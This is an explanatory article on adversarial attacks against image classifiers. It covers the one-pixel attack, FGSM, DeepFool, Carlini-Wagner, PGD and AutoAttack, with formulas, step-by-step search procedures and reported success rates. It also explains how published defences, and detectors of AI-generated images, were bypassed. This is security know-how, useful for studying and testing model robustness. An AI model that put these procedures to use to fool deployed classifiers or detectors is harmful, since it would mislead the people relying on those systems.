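# One-pixel and other adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and what they show about networks and human vision

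## How an image classifier works and what counts as an attack

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the classifier give a wrong label, usually through a change that would not mislead a person. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) shows a 32-by-32-pixel photograph of a dog that was labelled "airplane" after one pixel was changed. Other one-pixel changes to the same photograph produced each of the eight remaining wrong labels, all with about 100% confidence. Few images can be given every wrong label by changing one pixel, but many kinds of attack have succeeded against image classifiers since 2013.

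*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) gives two reasons to care about adversarial examples. An attacker might exploit them, and they suggest that the networks behind modern classifiers are not robust, so that slight departures from familiar images can ruin their performance. Many researchers have also concluded that these networks recognise objects differently from the human brain. To judge that claim, one needs to know what a classifier computes and what an attacker is allowed to do.

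### From pixels to a label

A classifier learns its task from a dataset, a collection of labeled images. Developers fit the classifier to the training images, then measure its accuracy on test images they held back. Most experiments on attacks draw their images from three datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Labels | Images | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits in grey | 10 | 60,000 for training | 28 × 28 = 784 |
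| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 |
| ImageNet (2012 contest version) | colour photographs of many sizes | 1,000 | about 1.3 million for training | 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 after resizing |

The CIFAR-10 counts come from Krizhevsky's official description, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. The datasets differ greatly in difficulty. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an MNIST network that mislabelled 0.94% of digits. It also used a version of AlexNet, the network whose success in the 2012 ImageNet contest set off the boom in deep learning. Without any attack, that version's top label was wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet photographs.

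An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three, for the strength of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers in all, which the classifier turns into ten scores, one per label. The simplest method, which Farhadi and Pratt (2025) start with in their lecture slides, is to multiply each number by a weight and add up the products. Each label has its own set of 3,072 weights, and training means finding good values for them.

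A convolutional network instead reuses small sets of weights, called filters, across the whole image. Each filter covers one patch at a time. The program multiplies the values in the patch by the filter's weights, adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats the sum. This produces a map of how well each part of the image matches the filter's pattern, which might be an edge between dark and light. The network that mislabelled the dog has 96 such filters in its first layer, each 3 pixels by 3, so each sum combines 27 numbers. A simple non-linear step follows, which commonly replaces every negative result with zero. The next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps, so later layers draw on larger and larger areas of the picture. A single altered pixel falls under nine positions of a 3 × 3 filter, so it disturbs a small block in each of the 96 maps, and the disturbed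 area widens with each further convolutional layer.

The last step, softmax, converts the raw scores into probabilities. If S(c) is the score for label c, its probability is

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / [exp(S(1)) + exp(S(2)) + … + exp(S(K))],

where K is the number of labels. Suppose there are only three, with scores of 8 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "frog". The exponentials are about 2,981, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to about 3,004, so "dog" gets 99.2%, "cat" 0.7% and "frog" 0.1%. A lead of five points looks modest, but each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and five points make them 148 to 1. If an attack swaps the scores for "dog" and "cat", the network is 99.2% confident of a cat.

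Confidence, the probability that softmax gives to a label, thus depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 1, −4 and −6 also give "dog" 99.2%, although each is seven points lower. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, point out that a label's probability can be raised just by lowering the other scores. The probabilities must also add up to one, so a classifier with no label for "none of these" has to divide the full 100% among the labels it has, whatever the image. The formula also doesn't ensure that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

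### How an attacker finds a change that works

Most attacks rely on the gradient of a score with respect to the pixels, a list that gives the rate at which the score rises or falls as each number in the image changes. Backpropagation computes all the entries in one backward pass through the layers. If the entry for the red value of some pixel is 0.02, raising that value by 10 should raise the score by about 0.2. This estimate holds only near the original image, because the network is not linear. Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient to map which parts of a photograph a network's label depended on, rather than to attack the network. Their map highlights the pixels with the largest entries, which need to change least to affect the score most.

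Training uses backpropagation too, but there the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. Developers measure error by a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For the dog in the example above the loss is about 0.008; after the swap with "cat" it is about 5. Writing θ for the weights, x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for a change to the image, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two problems side by side:

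- training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y), averaged over the training images;
- attack: keep θ fixed and choose δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y), with δ inside an agreed limit.

Without the limit, the attacker could succeed by pasting in a picture of a cat. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Researchers mostly use three norms to measure the size of a change. L0 is the number of values changed. L2 is the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. The table applies all three to a grey image of four pixels, with values 100, 50, 200 and 30.

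| Change to the four values | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, 0, −4, 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| +2, +2, +2, +2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, +200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

An L∞ budget of 2 allows an attack to change every colour value in the image by up to 2 steps out of 255. With an L0 budget of 1, it can change only one colour value, but by any amount. Su and colleagues also use an L0 budget, but they count pixels instead of colour values, so their one-pixel attack can change three of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph by any amount. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 steps out of 255 appears as 8/255, or about 0.031.

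None of these norms measures how noticeable a change is to people. Sliding a photograph one pixel to the left can produce a large L2 distance but hardly any visible difference. Mądry and colleagues mention small shifts and rotations among the natural changes that the norms fail to capture. Researchers use norms because they are easy to compute and compare.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Attacks also differ in the access they require. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has little or no knowledge beyond the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. With an image classifier, a white-box attacker can read the weights and compute exact gradients, while a black-box attacker has only the outputs. The search for an attack is harder when the classifier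 returns only the most likely label instead of the probability of every class. The one-pixel attack needs these probabilities but no gradients.

A black-box attacker can also use transfer, which occurs when an image made to fool one network also fools another. The attacker trains a substitute network, attacks it with full access to its weights, and submits the resulting images to the target.

A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. With ten labels, an untargeted attack can succeed in nine ways, so its success rate is not comparable to that of a targeted attack. Success rates obtained under different budgets are not comparable either.

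The usual measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a given budget. If a network gets 940 of 1,000 test images right, and an attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 leaves 450 of them right, its accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy at that budget is at most 45%, because a better attack might cause errors on some of those 450. According to NIST, the field has a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks and failed against stronger ones, and one group of researchers bypassed 13 published defences by tailoring attacks to each one.

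### Two kinds of adversarial image

Attacks on learned classifiers predate today's neural networks. In 2004 researchers fooled spam filters by changing the text of e-mails, as Serban and colleagues recount. Attacks on image networks followed in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change, measured by L2, that would give an image a label of their choosing. They could not find it exactly, so they used a standard optimisation method that balances the size of the change against the loss for the chosen label. On AlexNet, this changed the labels of a series of correctly classified photographs to "ostrich". The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reproduces an example of this kind with a photograph of a dog, and exaggerates the added pattern because it would otherwise be invisible.

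In tests by Szegedy and colleagues on MNIST, the direction of a change to an image mattered much more than its size. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly labelled, while far weaker changes chosen by the researchers' search made the network mislabel the digits every time. Some of the altered images also transferred, meaning that they fooled other networks, including ones with a different number of layers and ones trained on a separate half of the data. The weakness therefore could not be an accident of one network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues called the images "adversarial examples", a term still in use. NIST credits a group led by Battista Biggio with independently discovering the same approach that year, on simpler classifiers.

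A perturbed image is a normal picture with a change that alters the network's label but not a person's. The change can be visible. A person may easily spot a single bright pixel in a small photograph of a dog and still recognize the dog. *Adversarial Robustness*, a 2018 tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, describes a network that labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a faint pattern changes the label to "airliner", with 99% confidence.

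Nguyen and colleagues showed in 2014 that networks can also give confident labels to images that people cannot recognise as anything, which they called fooling images. AlexNet classified some patterns resembling television static as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. A perturbed image gets a different label from the original even though the two look the same to a person, while a fooling image can get the same label as a motorcycle even though a person sees nothing in common between them. A network could in principle be corrected for one of these errors and still make the other.

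Nguyen and colleagues took both results as signs of a difference between human and computer vision. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) went further and suggested that classifiers which do very well on test images have still not learned the true concepts behind the labels. These are natural interpretations, but they rest on an uneven comparison. An attacker builds the image using one network's own gradients or outputs, often over thousands of trials, and then shows it to a person, whose visual system nobody has searched in the same way. With fooling images, the network must also choose from its list of labels, while the person can answer that the picture shows nothing. It is therefore unclear whether either kind of image shows that networks and brains recognise objects in different ways, or only that researchers can search a network for mistakes far more thoroughly than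 they can search a person.

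## Attacks that change every pixel a little

The earliest attacks on image networks spread a faint change over the whole picture. Between 2013 and 2017 researchers developed five main ways to compute such a change. All five use gradients and therefore need white-box access, but they differ in how long they take and how close they come to finding the smallest change that fools the network.

### From a long search to a single step

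The 2013 attack by Szegedy and colleagues looks for the change δ that minimises

c · |δ| + loss(θ, x + δ, t),

where t is the label the attacker wants and every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1. The constant c sets the price of a large change. If the price is too high, the image barely moves and keeps its label. If it is too low, the change is larger than it needs to be. The attacker solves the problem for one value of c with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, then tries other values and keeps the smallest change that succeeds. For 64 photographs given to AlexNet, the average distortion was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps out of 255.

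Each value of c needs a new search, and each search needs many gradients. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that the method took more than 50 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on a laptop. At that speed, altering all 50,000 training images once would take about a month.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google, cut the cost to a single gradient in December 2014. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) sets

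δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

The attacker runs backpropagation once and keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient. The attacker then changes every value in the image by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss for the correct label y.

A linear score shows why such small moves add up. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph, each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the L∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one. Each move adds only about 0.0003 to the score, but all of them push the same way, so the total shift is

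3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the moves cancel out. The typical shift, up or down, then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

Both altered images are the same distance from the original, by L2 as well as L∞, but the aligned shift is 55 times the random one. After softmax, the aligned change multiplies the odds in favour of a label by about 2.6, and the random one by about 1.02. This is why random noise did so little harm to the digits in the 2013 tests. The gap also widens with the size of the image. An ImageNet photograph has 154,587 numbers, so with weights of the same size the aligned shift would be about 48 points. Networks with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, though, which reduces the effect.

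Goodfellow's team tried FGSM on several kinds of network. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, a simple linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered digits. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read digits altered by that much. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 mislabelled 87% of its altered images. For GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, moving each value in one photograph by about one step out of 255 changed the label. The team also trained networks on digits with random noise added, but this gave almost no protection against changes chosen to cause errors, and FGSM still fooled these networks on 86% to 90% of digits.

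Researchers dispute whether near-linear behaviour causes the weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This also limits FGSM, because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image, and that gradient becomes less reliable further away.

### Walking to the nearest boundary

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in November 2015, recomputes the gradient as it goes and stops as soon as the label changes. It starts from a case with an exact answer. If the sign of one linear score f(x) = w·x + b decides between two labels, the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary is

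δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

This is the straight line from the image to the nearest point where the score is zero. With the 3,072 weights of the last example and a score of 0.5, the formula changes each value by about 0.016, or about four steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

A real network is not linear, so DeepFool treats it as linear for one step at a time. It takes the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient of every label's score at the current image.
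2. For each wrong label, divide its gap in score to the current label by the length of the difference between the two gradients. The result estimates the distance to the boundary between the two labels.
3. Move to the closest of these boundaries, using the linear formula.
4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new image.

At the end, DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure that the image crosses the boundary. The procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest possible change, but it clearly did better than earlier methods in the comparison. The table gives the length of the change as a share of the length of the image, both measured by L2, with the time for one image in brackets. For FGSM, the researchers used the smallest budget that fooled the network on 90% of images.

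| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | 2013 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% (0.11 s) | 100% (0.02 s) | 25% (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% (1.1 s) | 12% (0.18 s) | 2.4% (over 50 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% (0.8 s) | 4.7% (0.08 s) | not tested |

On GoogLeNet, the FGSM changes were about 25 times as long as DeepFool's. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that a coarse attack could therefore mislead researchers about how robust a network is. On some datasets, FGSM also could not fool the network on every image, even with a very large ε. DeepFool moves an image to the nearest wrong label and cannot aim for a chosen one.

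### Carlini and Wagner's attack on raw scores

In 2016 a defence called defensive distillation seemed to have stopped all of these attacks. It trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities given by a first, with every score divided by a constant, such as 100, before softmax. The developers remove the division after training. In the original tests, this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

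*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the protection came from rounding. To give confident answers despite the division, the second network learns scores about 100 times larger than usual. If the dog's scores of 8, 3 and 1 from the previous section are multiplied by 100, "dog" leads by 500 points, and the probability of "cat" is so small that a computer using 32-bit numbers stores it as zero. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero. An attack that follows the gradient of the loss therefore has no direction to move in, even though a very similar image may fool the network.

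Their own attack avoids the problem by working with the raw scores, written Z, instead of the probabilities. For the L2 version, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(highest Z of any other label − Z of the target, −κ).

The second term is positive as long as some other label scores higher than the target. If κ is zero, the term becomes zero once the target leads, and the search then only minimizes the size of the change. With a larger κ, the search continues until the target leads by κ. To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, the attacker writes the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w.

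Carlini and Wagner chose this design by testing seven versions of the second term, combined with three ways of keeping the values in range. The worst version, based on the ordinary training loss that most earlier attacks had used, needed changes about three times as large as the best. They also rounded the pixel values in the finished images to whole numbers from 0 to 255, because a very small change may vanish when the image is saved. Most earlier work had neglected this step.

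The attack produced every chosen label on every image tested, against both distilled and ordinary networks. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, its average L2 change was 0.17 when it targeted the easiest wrong label, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. An L∞ version could give an ImageNet photograph any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. On the same ImageNet network, FGSM produced randomly chosen target labels 2% of the time.

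Carlini and Wagner's attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than its predecessors, though it never took more than a few minutes per image. In the comparisons of methods, it ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each of 20 values of c. For the L∞ norm, the same tests included a faster attack, a version of FGSM that Kurakin and colleagues had split into a series of small steps earlier in 2016. On ImageNet, it reached 99% of randomly chosen labels with an average budget of 0.01. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 100% with an average budget of 0.006, but took about ten times as long.

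### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made repeated small steps the basis of the most widely used attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step applies

x_new = Π(x_current + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x_current, y))),

where α is the step size and Π pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. With ε at 8 steps out of 255, a value that was 100 in the original can never fall below 92 or rise above 108. The attack begins at a random point within the budget, and the attacker can run it again from other starting points and keep the best result. Each step costs one gradient, so a 20-step attack costs about 20 times as much as FGSM.

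PGD's extra steps lowered accuracy further than FGSM did on a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's team had trained to resist attacks. The network labelled 87.3% of normal test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. On an ordinary MNIST network, FGSM alone cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% at a budget of 0.3.

A search by small steps can get stuck at a point where every small move lowers the loss, even though the loss is much higher elsewhere. To see how often this happened, Mądry's team started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many perturbed images that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better, and that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand all such attacks. The experiment supports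 this for the networks they tested. It could not rule out rare, much stronger perturbations, and it did not cover networks with misleading gradients, for which the conjecture later failed.

### Attacks that know less about the image or the network

The methods so far compute a new change for each picture. A universal perturbation is one pattern that alters the labels of many pictures. To find it, the attacker maximises the average loss over a collection of images,

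[loss(θ, x₁ + δ, y₁) + … + loss(θ, xₘ + δ, yₘ)] / m,

with the same δ in every term. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes how to do this with PGD, drawing a fresh batch of images at each step. The computation is long, but the attacker does it only once and can then add the pattern to pictures that did not exist when the search ended. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group developed the first such attack out of DeepFool. According to *Deep Bayesian Image Set Classification* (2021), a small sample of images was enough to build a pattern that worked on many others, and the patterns also carried over between quite different networks, including ResNet and two versions of VGG.

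Transfer lets an attacker succeed without access to the target's weights, but less reliably than a direct attack. In the 2013 tests on MNIST, changes just large enough to fool one small network fooled a slightly different one only 7% to 20% of the time. Fooling a heavily constrained linear classifier took changes more than twice as large, and these fooled the other networks 34% to 76% of the time. Transfer is therefore more likely to work if the attacker makes larger changes than the first network requires. Carlini and Wagner did this by raising the margin κ. Images that an ordinary network mislabelled with high confidence also fooled the distilled network, whose own gradients had been useless to earlier attacks.

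How the two networks were trained also matters. Seven steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network to 50.0% in a direct attack, and to 64.2% when the attack images were made using a second network trained in the same way. Attack images made using a network trained only on normal images had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 86.0%.

Attacks transfer more easily between many newer systems because those systems share parts. Developers often take a large pre-trained network, called a backbone, from a public source and train only a small final stage of their own. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested detectors built this way to spot AI-generated images. An attacker who knew only the backbone, and trained a substitute for the final stage, did about as well as one with full access to the detector. The most resistant detector used the DINOv2 backbone, and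 neither kind of attacker fooled it more than 62% of the time.

If the classifier returns probabilities, the attacker can also estimate the gradient by experiment. The attacker submits the image with one value raised slightly, then with the same value lowered, and divides the difference in the loss by the distance between the two settings. Each entry of the gradient takes two queries, so a full gradient for a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 6,144, and 20 steps of PGD take about 123,000. The attacker can use fewer queries by changing many values at once in random directions and averaging the results, but the estimate is rougher.

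Square Attack, published in 2020, does not use the gradient. It makes random changes within the budget and keeps those that help. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, gave it 5,000 queries per image. The robust CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group kept 53.1% accuracy under this attack, compared with about 44% to 45% under attacks that used the weights. Hiding a classifier's weights thus slows an attacker down, but offers limited protection if the attacker can submit thousands of images.

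### Why weak attacks made defences look sound

Defensive distillation was the first of many defences that blocked the search for adversarial images even though such images still existed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified three ways defences do this and a way around each.

| What the defence does | Effect on the gradient | How the attacker gets around it |
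|---|---|---|
| Adds a step with no useful slope, such as rounding the pixel values | It is zero, missing or wrong | Run the step as usual going forward, but put a smooth approximation in its place during backpropagation |
| Changes the image or the network at random each time | One gradient reflects only one random draw | Average the gradient over many draws |
| Passes the image through a long repeated computation, for instance to clean it | It shrinks to nothing or grows out of control | Rewrite the image in terms of another variable, so that the gradient can bypass the computation |

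The first remedy is often simple because a defence that cleans an image usually returns one much like the original. During backpropagation, the attacker can therefore treat the cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but accurate enough for an attack that takes many steps.

The three researchers then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers had claimed the defences could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely, within the budgets the developers had set, and the seventh in part. Four of the seven ended with an accuracy of 0%. The other two defences trained the network on perturbed images, and the one by Mądry's group kept an accuracy of 47%.

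Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds perturbed images that the gradient-based search missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each describes something that could not happen if the search were working well. The third is the easiest to check. An attacker who can change every value by more than half the full range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell identical images apart. Mądry's team nevertheless found a paper that tested its defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

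Researchers soon began to treat the list of five signs as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that defences that inject random noise into the network can hide gradients without showing the five signs.

### AutoAttack becomes the standard test

By 2020 most researchers tested their defences with PGD, but each team chose its own step size, number of steps and loss. The team choosing these settings had usually built the defence, and a poor choice made it look stronger than it was. Croce and Hein wanted a test with no settings to adjust. They traced PGD's failures mainly to its fixed step size and its use of the ordinary training loss.

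Their version of PGD starts with steps of twice the budget to explore widely. At set points, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far.

The second change deals with the weakness that had made defensive distillation look strong. Croce and Hein replaced the training loss with a ratio of differences between raw scores:

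−(score of correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For the dog with scores of 8, 3 and 1, this gives −5/7. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −500/700, which is the same number. A developer can therefore no longer thwart the attack, deliberately or by accident, just by making the scores larger.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds. Two are the new forms of PGD, one with each loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest successful change, much as DeepFool does, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 networks from recent papers on defences. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the network from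 Mądry's group, it was three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%.

Testing a network with only one attack can make it look robust when it isn't. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5% accuracy against the new PGD with the ordinary loss, but 0% against the version with the ratio loss. On another network, FAB changed no labels, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%.

AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers. AutoAttack also still finds errors that PGD misses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one ImageNet network, attacked at a budget of 4/255, kept 48.4% accuracy after 100 steps of PGD and 42.4% after AutoAttack.

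Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Their caution has proved justified for some later defences, which clean each image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that removes noise in many small random steps. These defences combine a long computation with randomness, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack tends to overrate them. PGD tests them more accurately when it uses exact gradients averaged over repeated random draws. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of work on testing, adds that even TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under certain settings.

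### How undefended classifiers fare today

The early attacks targeted convolutional networks, but many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) tested their attack, RisingAttacK, on two networks of each kind, all trained on ImageNet. An attacker usually wants one wrong label, but RisingAttacK has a harder goal, which is to make the network rank up to 30 chosen labels at the top of its list in a chosen order.

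Such an attack has to change many scores at once. RisingAttacK collects the gradients of the relevant scores in a table called a Jacobian. It then takes the table's singular vectors, which are patterns of change across the whole image, sorted by how strongly they affect the scores, and combines them step by step into a single perturbation. On all four networks, RisingAttacK did better than the best earlier method, QuadAttacK, on a measure that combines success rate with the size of the change. The results show that replacing convolution with a transformer does not remove the weakness, but they leave open whether transformers resist better than convolutional networks, because the measure compares attacks.

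More direct figures exist for CLIP, a widely used newer model that OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from pairs of images and captions instead of a fixed list of labels. CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. To classify a photograph, the user writes a short text for each possible label, and CLIP picks the one that best matches the photograph. In *AGFT*, Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026) attacked the undefended model with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255.

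| Test images | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.5% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 10.3% |
| STL-10 (ten kinds of object) | 96.9% | 33.1% |
| PCAM (tissue samples, two labels) | 58.3% | 0.1% |
| Average of 15 datasets | 66.2% | 6.2% |

PCAM has only two labels, so a model that had lost the information in the image would still be right about half the time by guessing. CLIP was wrong on nearly every image, so the attack had steered it to the other label. A budget of 1/255 lets each value change by one step, which is the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store and about the same change that fooled GoogLeNet in 2014.

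## The one-pixel attack

The attacks described so far change nearly every value in an image by a tiny amount. The one-pixel attack instead changes a single pixel, which it can set to any colour. Su and colleagues at Kyushu University in Japan posted a paper on the attack online in October 2017, and *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation* published the final version in 2019.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had already experimented with changing single pixels, but only as the first step of a larger attack. Their method altered about 30 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph and fooled two networks on about 98% of images. According to Su and colleagues, the single-pixel step was little better than a random search, and the earlier paper had not measured how often changing one pixel was enough to fool a network.

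A one-pixel change is small by the L0 norm but not by the others. On CIFAR-10, successful attacks changed each of the pixel's three colour values by an average of 123 to 145 steps out of 255, depending on the network. Changing all three values by 123 steps gives an L2 distance of 213 steps, or about 0.84 when colour values are scaled from 0 to 1. That is five times the average of 0.17 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on their own CIFAR-10 network. Changing every value in the image by 8/255 gives a larger L2 distance, 1.74.

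### How the search works

Each of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are some 17 billion ways to change one pixel. An attacker cannot try them all and, without the network's weights, cannot compute a gradient to guide the search. Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a search method that Storn and Price published in 1997. It keeps a population of possible solutions and combines them to make new ones.

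Each candidate is a list of five numbers, (x, y, R, G, B), which give the position of the pixel and its red, green and blue values. The search takes these steps:

1. Create 400 candidates at random. Every position is equally likely, and the colour values come from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127.
2. Apply each candidate to a separate copy of the photograph, submit the copies to the network and record the probabilities. In a targeted attack, a candidate is fitter if it gives the chosen label a higher probability. In the untargeted attack on ImageNet, it is fitter if it gives the correct label a lower one.
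3. For each candidate, make one child from three randomly chosen members of the population, r1, r2 and r3, using the formula child = r1 + F · (r2 − r3), with F set to 0.5.
4. Submit the child to the network. If it is fitter than the candidate at the same place in the list, it takes that place.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations. Stop early if the chosen label passes 90% or, on ImageNet, if the correct label falls below 5%.

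Suppose r1, r2 and r3 are (12, 20, 200, 30, 40), (18, 10, 250, 10, 90) and (10, 14, 50, 110, 30). Subtracting r3 from r2 gives (8, −4, 200, −100, 60), and half of that is (4, −2, 100, −50, 30). Adding this to r1 gives (16, 18, 300, −20, 70). Colour values must lie between 0 and 255, so clipping gives the child (16, 18, 255, 0, 70), a bright red pixel near the middle of the photograph.

The subtraction adjusts the step size. At first the candidates are scattered, so the differences between them are large and the children land far apart. As the candidates gather around a few promising pixels, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. Many versions of differential evolution also mix some of the parent's numbers into the child, which is called crossover, but Su and colleagues left this out.

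Early versions of the paper print a plus sign inside the bracket of the formula, and the 2018 survey by Serban and colleagues repeats it. The latest version online has the standard minus. With a plus, the average child would have twice the coordinates and colour values of the average candidate, so the search would drift towards one corner of the image and towards white.

Su and colleagues call the attack "semi-black-box" because it relies on the network's probabilities. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) questions the term, since only some real black-box systems give out probabilities. The same search can alter several pixels, and a candidate for a three-pixel attack is a list of 15 numbers, five for each pixel.

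### How often one pixel is enough

Reports of the attack often confuse two sets of CIFAR-10 images. Su and colleagues ran their main tests on a version from the data-science competition site Kaggle. This version has 300,000 images, some rotated, clipped, blurred or marked with a few bad pixels. The team chose it because images in practice also contain unknown noise. They later repeated the attack on the original CIFAR-10 test set, with small changes to two of the three networks.

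| | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kaggle version** | | | |
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.94% | 87.70% | 85.45% |
| Untargeted success | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Targeted success | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Average confidence in the wrong label | 79.40% | 75.02% | 65.25% |
| **Original test set** | | | |
| Untargeted success | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
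| Targeted success | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |
| Average confidence in the wrong label (untargeted) | 56.57% | 60.08% | 53.58% |

The latest version of the paper lowers the 72.85% to 71.66%. For each Kaggle image, the team ran nine targeted attacks, one for each wrong label, and counted an untargeted success if any of them worked. The attacks could give an image between 1.5 and 2.1 wrong labels on average, depending on the network.

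Untargeted success was two to three times as high on the Kaggle images as on the originals. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were harder to fool on the cleaner originals because they were more accurate and more confident on them. The Kaggle test also included photographs that the network had already mislabelled, treating the network's answer as correct, while the test on the originals used only photographs that the network had labelled correctly. The nine attempts per image do not explain the gap, because counting successes the same way on the originals left the rates there similar, at 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%.

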